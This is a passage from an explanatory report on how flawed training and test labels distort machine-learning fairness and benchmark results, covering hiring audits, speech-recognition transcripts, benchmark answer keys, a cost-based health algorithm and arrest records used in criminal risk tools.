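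### Hiring audits as a source of labels

In a pilot study, Lenders showed participants the same student profiles with the sex swapped, and participants predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was presented as a boy. Economists use the same idea in hiring audit studies, where they send employers invented résumés and randomly vary a trait such as age. Older and younger applicants are then equally qualified on average, so a difference in callbacks too large to be chance must be an effect of age.

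Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used this property to estimate how many labels discrimination had changed. Their data come from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 18.7% of applicants aged about 30 and 14.0% of those aged about 50 or 65.

Without discrimination, the two groups' callback rates should be equal. The researchers' repair changes labels in pairs, turning one younger applicant's callback into a rejection and one older applicant's rejection into a callback, until the rates match. Repairing the whole dataset would take about 408 pairs and leave both groups with a callback rate of 15.6%. It would change 2% of all labels but turn 16% of the younger applicants' callbacks into rejections.

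Random assignment lets the researchers measure the gap in callback rates, but not determine what rate both age groups should have had. If employers who ignored age would have called everyone back at the younger applicants' rate, correcting the labels would mean adding about 1,190 callbacks for older applicants and removing none.

Nor does it tell them which individual labels to change. For that, Sariola and colleagues estimate how much age mattered to each applicant:

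1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the rest of the résumé.
2. Predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one, with everything else unchanged.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first to get the estimated benefit of being younger.
4. Change the labels of the people for whom age seems to have decided the outcome, starting with the younger applicants who benefited most.

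For older applicants, the same logic would mean starting with those who would have gained most from being younger. The printed algorithm instead picks those who would have gained least, which may be a misprint.

The researchers then tested a common remedy that randomly deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until the callback rates match. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants. The table gives the random forest's false positive rate for younger applicants minus its rate for older ones, so a positive number means that the model favours the young:

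| Training data | Test labels | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Recorded | +3.8 |
| Callback rates equalised | Recorded | −3.1 |
| Callback rates equalised | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

Deleting cases to equalise the groups' totals seems to overcorrect and favour older applicants when the model is judged against the recorded callbacks, but the same model favours younger applicants when judged against the repaired labels, with a gap of 9.5 points for a neural network. Deletion removes some of the older applicants whom employers rejected for their age, but the others stay in the data as rejections, and the model still learns from them.

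The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. If the predictions stayed fixed, 408 swaps could move the gap by at most about five points, even if the model had selected every relabelled person. The reported change is 7.3 points, so something besides the relabelling seems to have contributed. The last row also favours the researchers' method, because the same procedure repaired both the training and the test labels. None of the models predicted callbacks well, with AUCs of about 0.58.

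Ordinary hiring data lack this random assignment, which can make the distortion worse. Sariola and colleagues resampled the résumés so that 90% of younger applicants but 10% of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that attracts callbacks. After the same remedy, the neural network seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against the recorded labels, but it favoured younger ones by 27 points when measured against the repaired labels.

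Even perfectly corrected labels would show only which applicants an employer who ignored age would have called back. An audit study cannot show who would have done the job well, because its applicants are invented.

### A gap that came from the transcripts

Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found labels that created an appearance of unfairness, rather than hiding it as the biased labels in the hiring data did. They set out to audit speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 Indian students, from cities and rural areas, who spoke English as a second language. An American audit had found that such systems made far more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, and they wanted to look for similar gaps in India.

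The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, deletes or inserts compared with a human transcript, divided by the length of that transcript. The human transcript is therefore the label. Mishra and Gorana hired experienced freelance transcribers, then corrected their work in two passes. The first pass undid the transcribers' changes to the speakers' grammar and wording, and the second restored filler words and half-finished words.

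All three systems did clearly worse for rural students when scored against the original transcripts. The gap disappeared when the corrected transcripts were used, and the error rates fell to around 0.1, which the paper describes as the industry's recommended benchmark. Rural students made more grammatical mistakes when speaking. The transcribers, who lived in cities, had fixed these mistakes despite instructions not to, while the systems had written down what the students said.

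Suppose a student says "She go to market" and the system writes exactly that. If the transcriber wrote "She goes to the market", the system's output counts as having one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 0.40, even though it is perfect. An auditor who trusted the transcripts might ask the companies to improve their systems for rural speakers, and a system trained to match such transcripts would get worse at recording what those speakers say.

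The sample is small, Mishra and Gorana report no significance test for the gap, and they made the corrections themselves. But their explanation is easy to check by listening to the recordings, and it accounts for why the scores improved only for rural speakers. Whether the American gap was also an artefact depends on how the American transcribers worked.

### Re-checked test sets

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are public test sets with an answer key, and errors in the key can make the better model look worse. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five online workers judged each flagged item sent for review, and they rejected the original label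 for about half of these items. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for one of quick sketches. It was 6% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images that workers had relabelled, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, the best model on the original labels of those images, fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, the worst, rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the relabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 3%.

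The comparison itself partly causes that reversal. A prediction cannot match both the old label and the new one, so the more old labels a model matches on these images, the fewer new ones it can match. The new labels also came from ResNet-50's predictions, which workers confirmed, and this gives an advantage to ResNet-50 and perhaps to the smaller model of the same type.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

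Audits of language-model benchmarks have since found much higher error rates. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that its makers removed the errors that people correctly identified in a bug bounty ending in March 2025. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues then had experts check every question, and used language models' attempts at each one as a further check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

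Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer changed, compared with roughly 8 to 12 points on the whole set. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, these revised questions must make up about a quarter of the set.

Correcting the answers did not change the order of the seven models with published scores on the whole set, except that two tied models separated. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. No model had scored much above 20% on those questions with the wrong answers, so the corrections raised all the models' scores and changed their order little.

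The size of the gains is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. They used models' answers to help find faulty questions, so they were less likely to notice an error when the models gave the same wrong answer as the key. They also reworded some questions, so scores can rise because of clearer wording as well as corrected keys.

#### Database queries

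Rankings changed much more in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026). The task is to turn an ordinary question into SQL, the language for querying databases. Jin and Zhu found errors in 263 of 498 examples (53%) from the BIRD benchmark and 76 of 121 (63%) from the Spider 2.0-Snow benchmark. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official answer also counts kindergarten.

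One study corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, changing 48 of them, and reran 16 systems on the sample. The systems moved by five places on average and by up to nine. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first, while the original leader fell to seventh. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32.

Each of the 100 examples is worth one percentage point, so part of this change could be chance. But the individual answers also show that some official queries were wrong. For 12 of the examples on which CHESS was newly marked correct, the researchers had changed only the official query, and in 11 of them CHESS's original query matched the corrected one. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, was newly marked wrong on two examples because it had left out the same keyword as the human annotators. Its score fell from 56% to 52%.

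| Test set | Share of items wrong | Change in scores | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6% found | Little overall | Little overall; near reversal on relabelled images |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About a quarter | Up 8 to 12 points | Almost none overall |
| BIRD sample | 48% | One system up 19 points, another down 4 | Five places on average |

The ranking of models changes when some models reproduce the labellers' mistakes and others don't. Errors that lower every model's score by about the same number of points don't change the order, even when there are many of them, so the share of wrong items does not determine whether the ranking changes.

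### Checking only the disagreements

Re-checking every label is expensive, so researchers often review only the cases where a model disagrees with the label. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for two language models that classified arguments. The original annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 supposed errors (29%) and in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 (42%).

Reviewing only the cases where a model disagrees with the labels can raise the model's score but cannot lower it. In the formula from the first section, measured accuracy minus true accuracy is (*a* − *d*) / n. The review finds the *d* wrong labels that counted against the model but none of the *a* wrong labels that counted in its favour. The argument study acknowledges that its annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

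*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, checked the answer key for mistakes only on questions where at most one model's answer matched it. It found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high-school exam and none in the keys to two other exams. The check would have missed a wrong answer in the key if two or more models had given the same answer.

#### Labels from language models

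Developers increasingly use language models to produce labels, either by annotating text or by judging other models' answers. The audit of database queries gives a rare measure of how reliable such labels are. Before the experts began, a reviewing program based on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries on each database and flagged examples as wrong. Human experts confirmed 83% of its reports on BIRD and 89% on Spider. On BIRD, it also found 86% of the 161 errors that an earlier team of experts had reported. A benchmark maker could use such a program to decide what to check first, but relying on its reports alone would add new errors to the answer key.

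Judging free text is harder, partly because people disagree about it too. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested language models on marking errors in summaries and concluded that they could not yet be fully trusted with the task. Instructions to be more lenient led the models to mark more errors. But two groups of human annotators also agreed poorly with each other. One group marked 176 errors and the other 154. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap was 0.34 when any overlapping passage counted as a match, and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. A difference between a model's labels and those of one group would therefore not be enough to show that the model was wrong.

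### What makes the second label better

In both examples, the second labels are better because they contain information that the first lacked. The exam results record the event that the participants were trying to predict, and anyone can compare the corrected Indian transcripts with the recordings. A later label without such added information would not necessarily be more accurate.

When the second label is only another opinion, the way researchers collect it matters more. Northcutt and colleagues had experts re-check part of ImageNet. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the original online workers. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) relabelled two collections of sentences translated into formal logic. Its annotators did not see the answers of the models under test, so those answers could not sway them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026),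 an audit of Icelandic test sets, annotators sometimes knew that a program had written or translated the items. The paper concedes that this knowledge, and the audit's focus on flaws, may have biased their judgements.

The ImageNet experts initially disagreed on 23% of images and settled those cases by discussion. They found problems with 16% of the images that the program had not flagged, which led Northcutt and colleagues to raise their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%. But more than half of those problems were photographs that fit two labels, such as a picture containing two objects, so the original label was correct but incomplete. Counting only labels that the experts judged wrong gives an error rate of about 9%.

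The definition of an error also affects the other audits. Jin and Zhu count an ambiguous question as an error, and 78 of their 263 faulty BIRD examples contain an ambiguity. Even if none of those 78 counted as errors, 37% of the examples would still be wrong, so the conclusion here does not depend on the definition.

Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer to a question in Humanity's Last Exam about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often drafts should be accepted when the same model does both steps. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. They changed it to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, and the question would be clearer if it specified whether it was about the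 theory or a real machine.

If only one answer counts as correct in such cases, a different judgement call is scored as an error. *TalkTag* (2026), which tested a program that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, allowed more than one correct answer. Its reviewers looked at 44 disagreements without knowing which answer was the program's. They preferred the program's answer in 5 and accepted both in 20. Counting every acceptable answer as correct raised the program's score on sentences containing errors from 67% to 83%.

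The 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam, more than a quarter of the set, have not been resolved in this way. Among the questions that failed the first check, most answers in engineering and the humanities could not be verified, while most in mathematics and biology were clearly right or clearly wrong. A corrected score is therefore more reliable in some subjects than in others, and dropping the uncertain questions would give more weight to the subjects where experts can agree.

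## A deployed health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Unlike the studies in the last section, the best-known study of label bias examined a system that was deciding what help people would get. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that a commercial algorithm had given to nearly 50,000 patients of a large academic hospital, along with the patients' costs and medical records.

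Hospitals use the algorithm to choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so hospitals assume that patients with the greatest health needs will benefit most. The data has no direct measure of future health needs either, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

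Predicting cost was the usual choice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The hospital's health system scored its patients in every enrolment period. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent their primary care doctors background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

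Outside researchers rarely see more of a commercial algorithm than its results. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, which came from the previous year's insurance claims. These were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, knew which label its developers had used, and could link each patient to later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

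The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, observed between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

### The same scores checked against cost and against illness

The researchers tested for calibration across groups twice, once with each label:

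| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs differ by 3% and 4%, but the number of conditions differs by 26%. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost would have passed the algorithm.

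Both results follow from a difference in spending. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than that of white patients with the same specific illnesses. For example, if a health system spent $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a prediction of $8,000 would be correct for both a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five.

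Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". In the oracle test from the first section, even a perfect predictor of cost would give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

Simple averages hide the difference, because care for Black patients in the sample cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients. Black patients had 12% more spending but 58% more active chronic illnesses. They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, and their care involved more dialysis and less surgery and specialist treatment.

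Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white one. The hospital's data don't separate these causes, but the bias in the label is the same whichever matters most.

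### Whether recorded diagnoses are a fair yardstick

The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect because it comes from diagnosis codes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that these codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. A patient who seldom sees a doctor will have few recorded diagnoses as well as few bills. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the true difference at the 97th percentile is larger than one condition. The codes could have created the difference only if doctors diagnosed Black patients more readily than equally sick white patients.

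The researchers' stronger reply uses biomarkers, which are physical measurements of how severe an illness is. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Black patients also had higher cholesterol, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. From earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6% difference in mortality and the blood sugar difference implies a 30% difference.

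Biomarker data also depend on access to care, because a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they seemed especially ill, the laboratory results would exaggerate the difference. Blood pressure is less prone to this problem because clinics measure it routinely.

The programme might also have changed enrolled patients' health before the researchers measured it. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. However, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) later found, in synthetic data from the study, that the error rates of cost as a proxy differ substantially between enrolled patients and others.

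### Three models that differed only in their label

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers then looked at the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and calculated what share of everyone's costs and conditions those patients accounted for:

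| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance "notably similar". On each outcome, the best and worst models are three to four points apart, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles across the models. Developers who compared only predictive performance could easily have thought the choice of label was minor.

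"Similar" slightly understates the difference, because the group chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions had 41% more of those conditions than the group chosen by the total-cost model. Changing the label would therefore give a hospital that wants to find the sickest patients a model that is both more accurate and fairer. The new model would lose some accuracy on total cost and very little on avoidable cost.

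Some users do want to predict total cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes that a developer may set out to find expensive patients to reduce spending. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm as Impact Pro, defended it on similar grounds. It said the study had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. This is a good defense for an insurer drawing up a budget, because cost is then the intended target and the label has no bias.

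Total cost is a poor prediction target for care management, even if a hospital's only aim is to save money. These programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home to try to prevent the crises that put people in hospital, so the savings have to come from avoidable costs. A model trained to predict avoidable costs identified more of them than the total-cost model did, and the share of Black patients in its high-risk group was about 50% larger.

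A hospital that has only cost labels can still improve its list somewhat by predicting cost from current health alone, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The study's abstract gives a larger effect than the label experiment does. Under the original algorithm, 17.7% of the patients above the 97th percentile were Black, and the abstract says that removing the bias would raise this to 46.5%. The number comes from a simulation:

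1. Take the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, swap the two.
3. Repeat with the next pair until the two patients at the threshold are equally sick.

This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The simulation uses the conditions that doctors recorded during the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance. It also only replaces white patients with Black ones, so it never adds a very sick white patient from below the threshold. The model trained to predict chronic conditions had to do so in advance, so its result is a better guide to what a new label could achieve. Black patients made up 26.7% of its high-risk group.

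Both figures are the Black share of the patients whom the algorithm automatically identifies. The abstract's phrase "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" could be misread as the proportion of Black patients who get into the programme.

### What doctors corrected

Optum also argued that the score does not determine who enters the programme. In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was one of many pieces of information used to select patients, the most important being "the doctor's expertise".

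The study had already tested how much that expertise changed. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and the researchers compared those patients with the ones that other rules would have selected:

| How the 1.3% are chosen | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
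| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second and third rules take the same number of patients from each score percentile as the programme did, so they show what doctors could have achieved with the scores they received. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, which could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than a random draw would have had.

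Doctors were not entirely free to choose, because enrolment also depended on factors such as the patient's practice and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. They may also have considered things the data don't record, such as whether a patient wanted to take part. But a doctor can correct a sick patient's low score only after noticing that it is wrong, and these figures show little sign that many did.

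### Changing the label

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then rebuilt the model with the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Since only the label had changed, it must have caused most of the original disparity.

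An independent reanalysis found an effect of similar size. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic records that the 2019 team released, which imitate the real ones without exposing any patient. They trained one model on cost and another on the number of chronic conditions, with the same inputs, and converted the cost predictions into predicted numbers of conditions. The cost model underpredicted Black patients' conditions by about 0.60 conditions more than white patients'. The gap was 0.13 for the model trained on the number of conditions.

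They also found a gap between women and men that the original study had not reported and that an audit for race alone would have missed. The cost model overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which was larger than the racial gap. The model trained on conditions showed no such gap between women and men.

When Modenesi and colleagues converted the commercial score in the same way, it looked accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient against 1.36 observed. But it underpredicted by 0.78 conditions for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and overpredicted for healthier patients. That group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients'. The score therefore disadvantaged Black patients partly because a larger share of their records was in the group it served worst, and partly because it underpredicted their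 illness by more within that group. These results describe the synthetic records and may not hold exactly for the real patients.

Choosing a better label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared the same three labels using 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and reports that a sample this size is enough to identify the least biased one.

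Milliman (2020), a consulting firm, tested two of its own diagnosis-based risk models on Medicare data and found no indication of racial bias, using a definition based on that of Obermeyer and colleagues. Milliman sells both models, and the result applies only to them.

A model can be unfair even if it doesn't predict cost. The US Veterans Health Administration uses models that predict hospitalisation and death. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* cites an unpublished analysis suggesting that one of them identifies too few Black veterans as at high risk of dying within a year. Deaths are much easier to record correctly than health needs, so the fault is more likely to be in the model than in its labels. The model relies heavily on age, and Black veterans tend to die younger.

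### Regulators and the market

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, also wrote to major health insurers.

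In July 2024, the same New York financial regulator told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination. That guidance concerns underwriting and pricing (Newsday, *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*), which are different decisions from choosing patients for care management.

It is unclear whether the corrected algorithm ever replaced the original. Obermeyer told a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), that the company had responded well at first and rebuilt the model with the researchers' unpaid help. But Obermeyer did not know which version the company was selling by then, and said that no company with a similar product had publicly given up predicting cost for this purpose.

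Wyden, who chaired the hearing, suggested that 100 million patients were still suffering discrimination. Obermeyer replied only that the algorithms still appeared to be in use. Wyden had started from an estimate that such tools influence the care of 150 million people, including patients who move up the list because of the bias.

Obermeyer (2024), *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written evidence for the hearing, complained that many developers market predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public programmes refuse to pay for such products unless the developers state what they predict. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) urged the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to apply a similar test by checking whether an AI system predicts what its maker says it does. Impact Pro would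 pass this test if Optum sold it as a predictor of cost, but not if Optum sold it as a predictor of need.

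## Arrests, diagnoses and instrument readings used as labels

The developers of the health algorithm could replace cost with a count of illnesses because hospitals had data on both. Many other models learn from arrests, doctors' diagnoses or bedside monitor readings, and their datasets contain no better label. Researchers have measured the errors in these records by comparing them with other sources, such as surveys and blood tests. The errors vary widely, even between arrests for different offences.

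### Arrests for drugs and drunk driving

An offence leads to an arrest only if the police learn of it and then catch someone. The buyer and seller of an illegal drug rarely call the police, so officers find most drug offences by looking for them, and they find more in the places they search more heavily.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs in the city. Police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did, because officers concentrated on certain areas. Another study they cite used mobile phone movements to measure how often people sped, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for speeding.

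*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a US government survey that asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving. Among men who admitted to these offences, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

Grunwald (2024), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Records*, compared arrests with self-reported offences for the same people. They were subjects of Pathways to Desistance, which followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. The middle column compares Black subjects with white subjects who had the same number of arrests. The last column converts that figure into a rough ratio of arrests per offence:

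| Offence | Fewer offences committed by Black subjects | Arrests per offence, Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 53% | 2.1 |
| Violent | 30% | 1.4 |
| Drug | 23% | 1.3 |
| Driving under the influence | 56% | 2.3 |

Hispanic subjects had committed 19% fewer drug offences and 46% fewer drunk-driving offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests.

These figures assume that all groups admit to offences equally readily. Under-reporting alone could explain the property figure only if Black subjects were less than half as likely as white subjects to admit to a given offence. A smaller difference, of about a quarter, would explain the drug figure. Grunwald found little evidence of such differences, with the possible exception of drug trafficking.

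The Pathways subjects were all serious offenders, and the result is less clear in a broader sample. *Perpetuating Disadvantage*, a dissertation based on a national survey of young Americans, adjusted for self-reported delinquency and found mixed evidence of racial disadvantage in arrests, convictions and imprisonment.

### Arrests for violence

Violent crimes usually have a victim who can call the police, and officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. For these reasons, some researchers treat arrests for violence as the least biased measure of offending. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that view on police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They used incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often the police made an arrest:

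| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, arrest records miss a larger share of the reported offences committed by Black people, which is the opposite of the error in the drug evidence.

Much of the difference comes from where the offences took place. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults with a Black offender but only 5% of those with a white one. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases in mainly Black areas or get less help from residents who distrust them, but the data can't distinguish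 between these explanations.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime in a statistical model. The size, and sometimes the direction, of the estimated effect depended on which crimes they gave more weight. They concluded that a single estimate could be misleading.

Grunwald's figure for violence can be reconciled with these results because Fogliato and colleagues start from incidents that the police know about, while Grunwald starts from everything the subjects admitted. Only about two in five violent victimisations were reported to the police in 2019, and victims' willingness to report varies. If victims reported 40% of simple assaults by white offenders and 55% of those by Black offenders, then at the arrest rates above, police would make an arrest in about 23% of all assaults by white offenders and 24% of those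 by Black offenders. Those reporting rates are invented, but a higher rate for Black offenders is plausible because people tend to report crimes against Black victims more often, and most violence occurs between people of the same race.

Surveys of crime victims also suggest that the errors in arrest data partly balance out, since the racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of people arrested. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* reports that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes, and to a lesser extent for property crimes. But national totals can match despite large errors in individual cities.

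### What arrest errors do to a risk tool

Suppose a tool predicts simple assault with a true AUC of 0.75 in both Memphis and Nashville, and 30% of the people it scores in each city later commit one. If arrests miss assaults at random at the rates above, the constant-rate formula gives a measured AUC of 0.69 in Memphis and 0.71 in Nashville, so an auditor who compared only AUCs would see little wrong.

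These label errors distort calibration much more. A person with a 40% risk of committing an assault has a recorded risk of about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A Nashville resident with a true risk of 20% therefore has about the same recorded risk as a Memphis resident with a true risk of 40%. A statewide tool trained on these arrests would tend to underestimate the risk of people with characteristics common in Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. A tool trained on drug arrests would instead tend to overstate Black people's risk relative to white people's. A label that counts any rearrest combines these errors, so the direction of its overall bias depends on the mix of offences.

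The errors also affect comparisons unrelated to race. Across the 16 states, police made an arrest in an average of 29% of reported rapes and 63% of reported aggravated assaults. If one person has a 20% chance of committing rape and another has a 20% chance of committing aggravated assault, their risks as measured by arrests are about 6% and 13%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that risk scores based on arrests could lead courts to treat sex offenders too leniently.

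Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the effect on four tools in current use. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate from national surveys how often each offence leads to an arrest, by age, sex and race.
2. Divide the number of arrests by that rate to estimate the number of offences. If 5% of offences lead to an arrest, 100 arrests imply 2,000 offences, of which 1,900 went unrecorded.
3. Distribute the unrecorded offences at random among people with court records in Harris County, Texas, giving more to those with more arrests for the same offence.
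4. Compare the scores of Black and white people of the same sex, age band and estimated offence history.

The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each tool's range:

| Tool | Same arrest history | Same estimated offence history |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
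| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |

An audit that compares people with the same arrest history would find small racial gaps in scores because the tools calculate scores largely from arrests. But if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, Black people have longer arrest records and higher scores than other people who committed the same offences.

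The evidence supports the direction of the change better than its size. The method assigns more unrecorded offences per arrest to groups with lower arrest rates, so a wider gap largely follows from the survey figures. The size also depends on who committed the unrecorded offences, which the surveys don't show. The gap for Black people remained when the researchers varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. Applying national arrest rates to one Texas county adds uncertainty. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that few studies had tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce into risk tools, so there is little research to compare these figures with.

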